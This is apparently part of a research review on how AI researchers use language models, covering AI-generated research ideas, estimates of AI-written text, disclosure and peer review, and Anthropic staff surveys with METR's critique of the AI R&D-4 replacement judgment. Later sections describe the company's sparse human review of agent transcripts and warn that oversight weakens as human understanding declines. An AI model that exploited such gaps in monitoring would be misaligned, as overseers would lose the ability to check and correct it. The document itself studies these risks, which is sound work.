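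The choice of human work may account for much of the change since 2024. Si and colleagues used ideas that researchers had mostly just thought of, whereas researchers had the chance to drop failed projects before writing the papers. Reviewers were also often able to guess the source of the AI proposals. They judged 86% of them to be AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive. The weakest, Llama 4 Scout, averaged 23, and without it the AI average would have been about 42. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but not on feasibility or expected success. A stronger model might narrow the gap further.

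Two large comparisons suggest how AI ideas differ from human ones. Zhong and colleagues found that, across more than 90,000 proposals, agents matched human researchers' choice of problem far more often than their choice of method. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, then gave those earlier papers to nine models and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas.

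Giving a model a few papers may encourage it to combine them, so models could do this less in ordinary use, where researchers often start from something else, such as a failed experiment. But many people do ask for ideas by pasting in a few papers, and the comparison suggests that many of the ideas they get will be combinations of those papers.

An AI idea that matches a later paper isn't necessarily good. In Zhong and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. *HindSight* (2026) reports that among 200 AI-generated ideas, those that a language model judged more novel were less likely to match a later paper (correlation of −0.29). The model may have given high ratings to ideas that only sounded new, but truly original ideas would also be less likely to match a later paper. Zhong and colleagues' reviewers did not see the AI proposals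 carried out, so their expectations of success could be wrong in the same way as the ratings from 2024.

### AI-written text in papers

Authors report using models mostly to edit, and researchers can check those reports against the words in the authors' papers. They first find words that models overuse. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study that compared 9,953 abstracts written by GPT-3.5 with 10,000 written by people and found 21 such words, including "delve" and "intricate". Researchers then count these words in papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to measure how often people use them unaided. Finally, they count the words in new papers and work out what mixture of human and AI text would produce the new frequency.

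Suppose "delve" appears in 1% of human abstracts, 21% of AI-written abstracts and 5% of new abstracts. If *a* is the share of new abstracts that AI wrote, then 21*a* + 1(1 − *a*) = 5, so *a* is 0.2, or 20%. Serious estimates combine many words so that one fashionable word can't distort the result.

The 17.5% estimate for computer science mentioned earlier is based on word frequencies. Nogueira and colleagues report it for abstracts in February 2024, along with 15.3% for introductions. At about that time, almost half of the researchers in Liao and colleagues' survey had used a model to fix grammar or phrasing. The two figures are compatible because the survey counted people who had ever done this, while word frequencies reflect how much of the text changed. If half of all authors had a model rewrite a third of their abstract, about 17% of the text would come from AI.

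Word-frequency analysis can miss a lot of AI use. A model that only corrects grammar may add no telltale words, and authors who know that "delve" suggests AI use can delete it. Newer models overuse different words, so a word list based on GPT-3.5 goes out of date. The method also can't detect help with code, ideas or literature search.

Authors who imitate the fashionable words can push the estimate up, but the words increasingly appear together, which suggests that imitation isn't the whole explanation. In the full texts of papers in a large biomedical archive, the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. A fashion for one word would not raise the correlation, though people could still be imitating a whole style.

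### What authors disclose

Many computer science conferences now ask authors to state how they used AI. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found such policies at 35 of 65 leading conferences. They also found statements in 64% of 2026 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, and in 40% of the papers that Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing accepted in 2025.

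Almost all of the ICLR statements (96.5%) mentioned editing, and 16.1% mentioned code, so only about one in ten ICLR submissions disclosed help with code (0.64 × 0.161). It is hard to believe that so few machine learning researchers used AI for code in late 2025. That summer, O'Brien and colleagues had found that when scientists who program were asked how often they used AI for it, the most common answer was "sometimes". Some statements were also boilerplate. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same one, word for word, in 95 submissions with no shared authors, and a detector classified it as AI-generated.

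ICLR required submissions to its 2027 conference to include a section on AI use and listed the tasks to report. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read this section in 160 randomly chosen submissions and sorted the submissions by the most extensive use their authors reported.

| Most extensive use reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing help, including translation, literature search and figures | 61 | 38% |
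| Code | 37 | 23% |
| Research help, such as ideas, analysis or proofs | 37 | 23% |
| Research work done largely by AI, such as running experiments | 24 | 15% |
| AI only as part of the paper's method | 1 | 1% |
| No AI | 0 | 0% |

In this sample, 61% of papers reported something beyond writing help. The true share may be higher, because Leysen and colleagues placed vague statements at the lowest level they could mean. Coding agents improved between the two conferences, so some of the increase since 2026 is probably real. But a list of tasks also reminds authors of uses they might otherwise leave out, and it can draw out detailed statements. The one in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports using AI for more than a dozen tasks, from finding research topics to formatting references, and names several others done without it.

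#### Do authors under-report?

Disclosure of AI use is rare outside computer science conferences. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 75,000 papers published since 2023 in all fields and found that 76 disclosed AI use. Many of the others were presumably written without AI, so fewer papers failed to disclose it than these figures suggest. In a later analysis that accounts for this, cited by Leysen and colleagues, He and Bu estimated that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

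Authors may fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. Leysen and colleagues cite experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use and thought AI users less competent. In their own experiment, they changed only the AI-use statement in 150 ICLR submissions and had six AI models review the resulting versions, though two models saw only some of the statements. Statements about help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings of any model that saw them. All six models gave lower ratings on average to versions that credited AI with the whole paper, and three gave significantly lower ratings to versions stating that an AI agent had run the experiments. Nobody seems to have tested how human reviewers react to these statements. So far, there is more evidence of a penalty for disclosing extensive AI use than for disclosing the kinds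 of help most authors report.

Researchers may also have innocent reasons for not disclosing their use of models. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who on average thought that authors rarely need to disclose help with readability. Some policies require authors to disclose any use, but none of the four major computing societies specifies what details to include. A lead author may not know that a co-author used a model to write a plotting script. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) adds that disclosure policies tend to overlook how demanding disclosure statements are to write, and that authors worry about how others will see their AI use.

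The low figure for code at ICLR 2026 probably reflects under-reporting, whatever the motive. Penalties may not solve this. *Paper Copilot* (2025) notes in its own statement that its conference could reject a paper for not disclosing significant use, but a conference can enforce such a rule only if it can detect undisclosed use.

### Peer review

Kim and colleagues cite an early word-based estimate that AI may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of peer-review text at several computer science conferences. That is well below the share of reviews, about half, in which the detector Pangram found signs of AI under ICML's ban. The difference suggests growth, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a review with a few AI-polished sentences could count fully in the second. Kim and colleagues also cite a test in which detectors often labeled human-written reviews as AI-written when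 a model had only polished them.

ICML's organizers caught 398 authors breaking the ban while reviewing, and rejected 497 of their papers. Survey respondents who admitted to breaking the rules often blamed their workload or said they were unsure which uses counted. Reviewers were also confused about the permissive rule, as 36.5% of those under it reported at least one use that it forbade.

Reviewers who used models generally said they wrote better reviews in less time. Kim and colleagues could check the claim about quality because ICML had randomly assigned some papers and some reviewers to the two rules. Area chairs rated the reviews' quality.

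Papers under the permissive rule received reviews that were 7% longer and scored 0.08 points higher for quality, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length removed about half of this small quality advantage. When reviewers under different rules reviewed the same paper, their reviews showed no difference in quality. The rules had almost no effect on the papers' scores or on which papers the conference accepted.

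The experiment compared rules, and many reviewers ignored theirs, so these results don't show that models are useless to reviewers. Pangram classified 35% of reviews as human-written under the permissive rule and 48% under the ban. Because the difference in AI use was modest, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on quality. It did not measure how long reviewers spent, so the only evidence that models save them time is their own reports.

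## Delegation and replacement: surveys of Anthropic's technical staff

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it. For the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and used their answers as its main evidence that the model could not. Anthropic has since surpassed the models covered by both surveys, and its newer figures come from work records instead of staff opinion.

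### Using a model without handing over the work

A researcher who asks Claude one question during an afternoon of programming can count the whole afternoon toward the share of her work in which she uses Claude, but only work she accepts with little or no checking counts as delegated. A model counts as a replacement only if it could do the whole job, including deciding what to do next.

Ines, the invented doctoral student, put her share of work at 60% and her delegation at 10%. A 40-hour week like this one would produce those figures:

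| Task | Hours | Does a model play a part? | Does she accept its work unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing experiment code | 12 | Yes | No |
| Plotting results and tidying log files | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Finding and reading papers | 4 | Yes | No |
| Drafting her own paper | 4 | Yes | No |
| Interpreting results | 6 | No | |
| Planning, meetings and reviewing | 10 | No | |

She uses a model in 24 of the 40 hours and delegates four. The difference comes from how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it is to find. She can see at a glance if a chart is wrong, but a bug in the experiment code is harder to spot. A better model might not change her habits much. Even if it made a mistake in one script in a hundred instead of one in ten, she might still read every script, because a single bad script could ruin the paper.

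Replacing Ines would be harder than increasing the delegated share of her work to 90%. Somebody would still have to do the remaining tasks, such as persuading the department to provide more processor time, though these may take only a few hours a week.

### The August 2025 survey

Anthropic recruited 68 of its 132 respondents by posting the survey in several internal chat channels. It recruited the other 64 by messaging five to ten people on each of 20 teams across research and product work, and 31% of the 207 people it messaged answered. The direct messages probably produced the more representative group, since people who respond to an open post about Claude may be unusually keen on it. Anthropic did not publish separate results for the two groups, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

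The full questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, has 24 questions. For most of the percentages below, respondents chose one of five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%.

| What Anthropic asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of work that involved Claude or other AI tools 12 months earlier | 28% on average |
| Share of work that involves Claude now | 59% on average |
| Share of Claude-assisted work that nobody would otherwise have done | 27% on average |
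| Share of Claude-assisted work the respondent would not have enjoyed doing | 44% on average |
| Share of work the respondent could fully delegate to Claude | More than half chose 0–20% |
| Uses Claude daily for debugging | 55% |
| Uses Claude daily to understand existing code | 42% |
| Uses Claude daily to build new features | 37% |

The averages are less precise than they look because respondents answered in bands. If Anthropic counted each band as its midpoint, a person who had used no AI a year earlier would have counted as 10%, and one who used Claude for everything as 90%. Each answer could then be wrong by up to ten points, so the true average behind the 59% could be between 49% and 69%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, except near the ends of the scale. A respondent who thought Claude had led to no new work would still have counted as 10%, so the 27% may be too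 high.

#### Growth over the year

The rise from 28% to 59% depends on what people remembered about the summer of 2024, and anyone who had joined Anthropic since then had to describe a previous job. The question about the past covered "Claude/other AI tools", while the one about the present covered only Claude. If staff still used other companies' tools in 2025, their total use of AI grew by more than the reported rise.

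Usage records also suggest that staff gave Claude more to do. Anthropic analyzed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August 2025. The longest run of actions without human input in each transcript averaged 9.8 in February and 21.2 in August. People stepped in 4.1 times per transcript, down from 6.2, even though Anthropic estimated that the tasks had become harder.

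The Claude Code transcripts don't depend on anyone's memory, but they can't show whether a person read the result carefully. A user could leave an agent alone for 20 actions and then spend an hour checking its code. The transcripts were also sampled in a way that allows comparisons between kinds of task but not of total work, so the rise in building new features from 14% to 37% of Claude Code use doesn't mean that staff built more than twice as many features.

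#### Why use was high and delegation low

The most common daily uses help explain the gap. People who ask Claude to explain code want to understand it, so there is nothing to delegate. Debugging often needs a person to say what the program should have done. Respondents used Claude less often for high-level design and planning, which people tended to do themselves.

Staff who explained their answers on delegation said they worked back and forth with Claude and checked its output, particularly when a task was complex or a mistake would have serious consequences. Anthropic concluded that its staff set a high standard for calling something "fully delegated".

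The delegation question was about how much work staff *could* hand over, which may differ from how much they did. An engineer might keep a task that Claude could do because she enjoys it or wants to stay in practice. The lowest band is also wide enough to include both someone who could delegate nothing and someone who could delegate a full day of a five-day week. Anthropic reported that "more than half" chose this band, so a sizable minority may have thought they could delegate more than a fifth of their work, but it did not report how those answers were spread.

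Part of the high share of work done with Claude came from new tasks. Respondents mentioned interactive dashboards, extra documentation and tests, and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. Staff used Claude in 59% of their work. If 27% of that was extra, then about 16% of all their work (0.59 × 0.27) would not have happened without Claude, and they used Claude in about half of the rest (43 of the remaining 84 percentage points). This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that staff mostly used Claude on work they would have done anyway.

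Anthropic also asked staff to forecast the share of their work that would involve Claude in August 2026 and the share they would be able to delegate. It did not publish the answers, which could now show whether people inside a leading AI company foresaw how quickly their own work would change.

#### The company's caveats

Anthropic warned that people with strong views on Claude may have been more likely to respond, and that employees answering by name may have overstated its benefits. It also thought the results probably did not apply to other organizations at the time.

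Because respondents answered by name, the figure for share of work may be too high and the figure for delegation too low. An engineer may be happy to tell her employer that Claude helps with most of her work, but less willing to admit that she accepts its code without reading it.

#### Researchers and engineers

The survey's published results don't show how AI researchers in particular used Claude. Anthropic asked respondents whether their role was all research, mostly research, evenly split, mostly engineering or all engineering, but did not break down the results by their answers. Some readers overlooked the researchers entirely, including Shibu (2025), who in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* described the respondents as 132 of the company's engineers.

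Anthropic split its Claude Code records by team. The pre-training team, which helps train Claude, used the tool mainly to build new features (54.6% of its use), and much of this work was running extra experiments. The alignment and safety team and the post-training team, which works on the later stages of training, used it for front-end development more than other teams did, often to chart their data, but this was only about 7% of each team's use.

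These percentages describe how each team divided its use of Claude Code, so a team that rarely used the tool could have the same percentages as one that used it all day. The percentages do suggest that researchers used Claude for code and charts, the parts of a project that Ines also gives to her agent, and that some of the time saved went into more experiments.

### Could Claude Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher?

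Anthropic asked the replacement question because of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets levels of model ability at which the company must take extra precautions. A model reaches the AI R&D-4 level if it can fully automate the job of a remote, entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic is concerned that such models could speed up AI development until its methods for assessing and limiting risk no longer worked. For a model at this level, Anthropic must meet a set security standard and explain how the model might pursue goals its developers did not intend and how the company has reduced that risk.

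Tests can rule out a model as a replacement for an entry-level researcher if it fails tasks that such a researcher could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that this approach stopped working. The model scored 0.61 on a set of small research projects, where a score below 0.60 would have ruled it out. On another task, it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast with experimental software around the model, and 190 times as fast at best with the company's standard software. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300 times.

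Opus 4.6 still failed some tests. It built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, but this passed only 66% of the harder checks, and Anthropic required 90%. The company nevertheless decided that its tests could no longer settle the question. The tests were too short to show whether a model that passed them could do the job.

#### The question and the answers

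Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether there was a better than even chance that, within three months, improved tools and scaffolding could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. *Scaffolding* is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and access to tools.

Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, and people who seldom use a model may not know what it can do, so neither group alone would be an ideal sample.

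At first, 11 of the 16 thought replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five, because some of their answers seemed inconsistent. For example, some expected replacement but doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic said that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different standard, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

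Respondents doubted that the model could manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguity, or understand the company's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. They also mentioned its poor judgment about simple solutions and its trouble revising a plan when new information came in. But several thought it had enough raw ability for the job. It had sometimes finished an entry-level researcher's week-long task in less than a day with some human guidance.

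The guidance makes a large difference in long tasks. If a week's work has ten steps, each dependent on the one before, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes all ten correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). A person who catches the occasional error can keep the project on track with little effort. The same model could save an experienced researcher days of work and still be a poor replacement for a junior one. An agent that reliably noticed its own mistakes would do much better than this calculation implies.

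Anthropic also examined internal use of Claude Code and found many real research and development tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This supports the survey's final result, although Anthropic did not say how many failures it found.

#### What depended on the answer

A different answer might have changed little about how Anthropic released the model. Opus 4.6 already had the security protections that AI R&D-4 requires. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than that one, to avoid depending on such a difficult judgment.

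Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the danger of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and development. The report based this claim about Opus 4.6 mainly on the survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead based on an employee survey, though he considered every other company's system worse.

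### METR's review

The evaluator METR published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026, after Anthropic had shared the survey questions and a summary of its follow-up conversations. The review sorts its objections by severity. METR found none serious enough to reject the risk report's conclusion, but several raised real doubt about the argument for it.

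#### The answers on offer

The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance of replacement, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody expected the model to qualify. A 40% chance is far too high to support a claim of very low risk. METR considered this a significant problem, and a larger sample would not fix it.

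METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, since its own experiments with software developers had shown that people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work. The replacement question was even harder to answer, because respondents had to imagine how well a model they might not have used for long could perform, at best, after three months of work on tools.

#### Sample and framing

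METR treated the small sample as a lesser issue. If 17% of all technical staff had believed that the model qualified, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about one time in 20. Anthropic's sample wasn't random, so it is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

The questionnaire's wording may have encouraged cautious answers about the model's abilities. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and told staff in an opening line that it would help decide whether the model reached level 4. METR did not object in principle to telling people the purpose, but thought the title and opening line could influence them. The heading of the table containing the key question was more leading, because it described abilities that a replacement would have and that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

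#### The five follow-ups

Anthropic had a good reason to contact people whose answers conflicted, but it contacted only those whose answers implied a more capable model. Some of the 11 who said "unlikely" may also have misread the question, perhaps by assuming too high a standard. Because Anthropic didn't ask them, the follow-ups could only lower the count of people who thought replacement possible. METR added that employees may feel more pressure in a direct conversation than in a questionnaire, though it had no reason to think, from the summaries it received, that Anthropic had pressed these five people hard.

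One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted the response as a "no". In its original review, METR criticized the company for treating a missing answer as a negative one.

| Version of the result | Unlikely | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
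| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic's final count | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| METR's correction | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report, so it left this criticism out of an updated review. It recommends that readers use the original review.

One missing answer makes little difference. The other four people changed the results more, by moving from "likely" or "already possible" to "unlikely" after talking to the company. The first answers are probably too high, given the contradictions, and the final ones may be too low.

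#### Whether replacement is the right test

Even a perfect survey on replacement might have missed the danger because, as METR pointed out, AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the direction of research. For example, a company whose agents did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results might still employ researchers to decide what to study. In its argument, Anthropic treated the absence of full automation as enough to make the risk low and did not address this possibility.

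#### Recommendations and agreement

METR recommended that future surveys include an answer such as "Very unlikely (below 1%)" or let people enter any percentage. It asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how much access each respondent had to the model and for how long. It also suggested evidence that doesn't rely on opinion, such as how quickly training methods become more efficient and how much the company spends on different parts of AI research.

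METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons. It had run its own tests on the model, and after months of use outside Anthropic there were no credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

These months of public use also partly test the staff's forecast. Anthropic had asked about the next three months, and most of that period had passed when METR finished its review on April 27. Nothing by then suggested that better tools had enabled Opus 4.6 to replace a researcher, so the staff's final answers were probably right, even though the survey was a weak method.

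METR was not fully independent in this work. A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, and METR has said it wants to end that arrangement in future reviews. Anthropic removed nothing from the published text, which contains plenty of criticism.

### What has changed since

METR limited its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic has since released much stronger ones. Anthropic's staff poll on Claude Mythos Preview asked about productivity instead of replacement, and Redwood Research disputed what Anthropic inferred from it. Anthropic discussed automated AI research again in its August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to July 15 (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*). In September it introduced a measure that doesn't rely on staff estimates.

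#### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks in each category. A separate copy of Claude then graded how automated each category was on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

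By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. It at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work and worked fully autonomously on none.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) explains the two middle terms. AI *collaborates* when it does large pieces of a task under close human direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. It *leads* when it does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

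The 26% figure doesn't show whether delegation has increased since the 2025 survey, because "fully delegate" in that survey was open to interpretation. If respondents took it to mean no checking at all, the closest match is full autonomy, which is at zero. If they took it to allow a light check, it could include much of the work that Claude now leads.

The comparison is clearer for use. The 59% from 2025 included work in which Claude played any part. The newer figure is much higher, at more than 90%, even though it includes only work in which AI does large pieces. The first figure is based on people's working time and the second on kinds of task, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

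The February figure is consistent with the Opus 4.6 survey from the same month. A model that led less than 1% of the company's research and development was probably a long way from replacing a researcher, as staff finally said. But the task list came from July's records, so it may omit work that people did in February and had dropped or reorganized by then.

The index avoids faulty memories and pressure from an employer, but it relies on Claude to judge Claude. Work records may also favor the AI, because an agent logs every action, while a researcher may spend two hours deciding whether to believe a result and leave no record of it. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, who could verify figures like these.

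#### How much people still check

Anthropic states in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues cite one project from that account in which agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. They also report that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase.

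Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic review at most about one in a million records of agent activity. They base this on the company's monitoring system, which flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. These reviews are safety checks for harmful behavior, and the estimate doesn't count engineers who read code their own agents wrote, so it is weak evidence of how often staff accept work unchecked.

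Anthropic has also reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which suggests that people remain heavily involved. Some of that waiting may happen while users sleep or attend meetings, but an agent with full responsibility for its task would have little reason to wait.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that people still choose overall research directions and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. They expect companies to start handing over some of these decisions soon. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but has not said which.

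#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has announced that it met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the term refers to a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

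OpenAI's intern milestone is lower than Anthropic's standard for replacement. A person still defines the task and directs the work of an intern-level system, whereas an entry-level researcher at Anthropic has to handle ambiguous tasks and weigh the company's priorities. However, the milestone involves tasks of several days, which is close to the week of work that Anthropic staff doubted Opus 4.6 could manage alone. OpenAI's announcement describes what a system can do and doesn't show how much of their own work its researchers delegate.

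OpenAI has also measured how much its agents work. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026 OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. This figure includes failed attempts, so if five agents try the same problem and four fail, the work of all five counts. Agents therefore did 85% of the total work (5.7 out of 6.7 workdays), but not necessarily 85% of the useful research.

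A few very large projects could also account for much of the total. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or 110,000 eight-hour agent workdays, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A thousand researchers each using 5.7 agent workdays per day would take about four working weeks to use as much. If OpenAI counts such runs, the average may be far above what a typical researcher there uses.

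OpenAI also publishes its agents' success rates on different kinds of research task, using the same list of task types as Anthropic but not the levels of automation. Success rates measure what agents can do when assigned a task, so they are more relevant to replacement than to delegation. Pistillo and colleagues give no figures on delegated work for Google DeepMind, and there seems to be no public survey of its staff comparable to Anthropic's.

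## What researchers value and what worries them

Most of the benefits researchers describe, such as clearer English or less tedious programming, go to the person using the language model, while the problems they worry about often affect other people, including reviewers and students. Few surveys cover how AI researchers feel about using models in their own work, so much of the evidence comes from other scientists and from Anthropic's engineers.

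### When one author's gain is a reviewer's loss

One respondent to Liao and colleagues' survey feared a flood of AI-assisted papers that read fairly well but are shallow and wrong in the details. More papers would also mean more reviewing. Suppose researchers each write three papers a year, each paper needs three reviews, and the same researchers share the reviewing equally. Each then writes nine reviews a year. If language models allow everyone to write four papers, each has to write twelve reviews, which adds 12 hours of work a year at four hours per review.

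This may be a good trade if the fourth paper is worth reading, but if it is thin, reviewers get little for their time. Authors as a group may not gain either, because a conference that accepts a fixed number of papers will reject more of them. Ines, the invented doctoral student, can't fix this alone. Holding back her fourth paper would take a line off her CV and only reduce the group's reviews from 12,000 to 11,997.

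*The Research Guide* (2026) cites a study of 41.3 million papers which found that AI adoption narrows the topics scientists pursue and reduces engagement between them. The study concerns AI in general, so its results may not apply to someone who uses a language model to fix grammar. Choosing a question because AI handles it well may make sense for an individual researcher, but if everyone does the same, other questions go unstudied.

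Liao and colleagues noticed that respondents tended to trust their own limited use of models and to worry about heavier use by others. They linked this to people's tendency to think they are better than average. Respondents could also be right, since a few careless authors can submit many papers.

### Who sees the most benefit

Liao and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 1 to 5 how much language models help with each of the six research tasks. Editing averaged 3.4 and information seeking 3.2, and no other task averaged more than 2.6.

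Researchers with up to three years of experience gave higher ratings than those with at least 11 years (3.20 vs. 2.76). Non-White researchers gave higher ratings than White researchers (3.14 vs. 2.67). These two differences overlap somewhat, because the non-White respondents were less senior on average. Non-native English speakers saw more benefit in editing than native speakers did.

Many respondents wrote about fairness without being asked. Some no longer spent hours correcting their English, and others could analyze data without knowing how to program. One respondent thought models made competition fairer for researchers in developing countries with little funding. The field also benefits if reviewers stop rejecting good work because of its English. However, the ratings show which researchers feel helped but don't measure whether their careers improve. The best models also often cost more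 than poorly funded researchers can afford.

### Broader and more ambitious work at Anthropic

Anthropic interviewed 53 of the engineers and researchers who took its August 2025 survey, choosing those who responded first. Most of the interviewees whose roles it mentions were engineers.

Many had begun to work outside their specialty. One back-end engineer built a complex user interface with Claude and surprised the company's designers. Another person said that building, meeting and revising used to take a couple of weeks and now took a couple of hours, with colleagues giving feedback on the spot.

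Claude also let people try more ideas. One researcher ran many copies at once, each exploring a different approach to the same problem. This helps less when researchers have to wait for processors to run their experiments, as in Ines's department.

Some interviewees found it easier to start tasks they had been putting off. One said Claude helped them keep working on tasks they would previously have given up on immediately.

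As in the survey, staff may have been too positive because they were answering their employer. But they also raised many worries about Claude, which are probably more credible than the praise because staff had less reason to exaggerate them.

### Errors that are costly to check

Some Anthropic staff spent more time on certain tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out how it functioned. One security engineer described a proposed solution that was clever but dangerous in a way only an experienced person would have recognized. Liao and colleagues' respondents named invented information as one of the main risks.

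Whether a model saves time can depend mostly on how long its output takes to check. Suppose Ines needs an hour to write a script by hand. An agent writes it in 5 minutes, she checks it in 20, and one script in four needs an hour of repairs, which adds 15 minutes on average. The average total is 40 minutes, so she saves 20. If checking takes 45 minutes, the total rises to 65, and writing the script by hand would be faster.

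Anthropic's interviewees dealt with this by giving Claude work that was easy to verify or didn't need to be very good, such as throwaway research code. This approach is reasonable for charts and small tools but less helpful for experiment code, where mistakes are hard to spot.

### Loss of skill

People often learn things by accident while solving a problem. An Anthropic employee said that someone debugging by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the person learns less.

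Computing graduate students discuss the same concern online. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) analyzed 54 Reddit threads. Commenters warned that students who delegate debugging, reading or checking sources get the output without learning the skill the task was meant to teach. They mostly blamed accepting output without inspecting it, rather than model use itself.

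Anthropic calls one version of this problem the "paradox of supervision". People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude may weaken those skills. One interviewee worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to work without it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the related idea that human oversight becomes meaningless once people's understanding falls below a critical level.

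Several interviewees were unconcerned. Some compared the change to earlier ones in programming, when higher-level languages freed people from managing memory by hand. But a programming language translates instructions by fixed rules, while a model's output may not match the request, so its user still has to be able to judge the result. Another engineer admitted to losing skills but thought the skills would come back if needed. That may be true for someone who once had them, but it doesn't help a student who never learned them. One senior engineer said they would worry more if they were earlier in their career.

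One interviewee said they were learning faster because Claude made it quick to test ideas, and another said they sometimes avoided Claude to stay in practice. Nobody tested the interviewees' skills, so it is unclear whether those skills had declined.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

One Anthropic employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. Another depended on their team 80% less than before, but found the remaining 20% crucial. About half of the interviewees said they collaborated as much as ever, while others worked with Claude more than with any colleague. Some were glad not to take up other people's time.

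A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked fewer questions, though they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. If that is right, the junior staff benefit, and the main loss is the senior engineer's enjoyment.

But a colleague can also point out that someone is asking the wrong question. If Ines asks an agent how to make her script faster, it will probably do so, while her supervisor might ask why she is running that experiment at all. Taking only the hard questions to colleagues works if junior people can tell which ones are hard.

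### Authorship, disclosure and integrity

In *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool*, Kapania, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the ethical concerns of researchers in human-computer interaction, the part of computer science that examines how people use technology. In late 2023, they surveyed 50 researchers and interviewed 16, all of whom used language models in their research.

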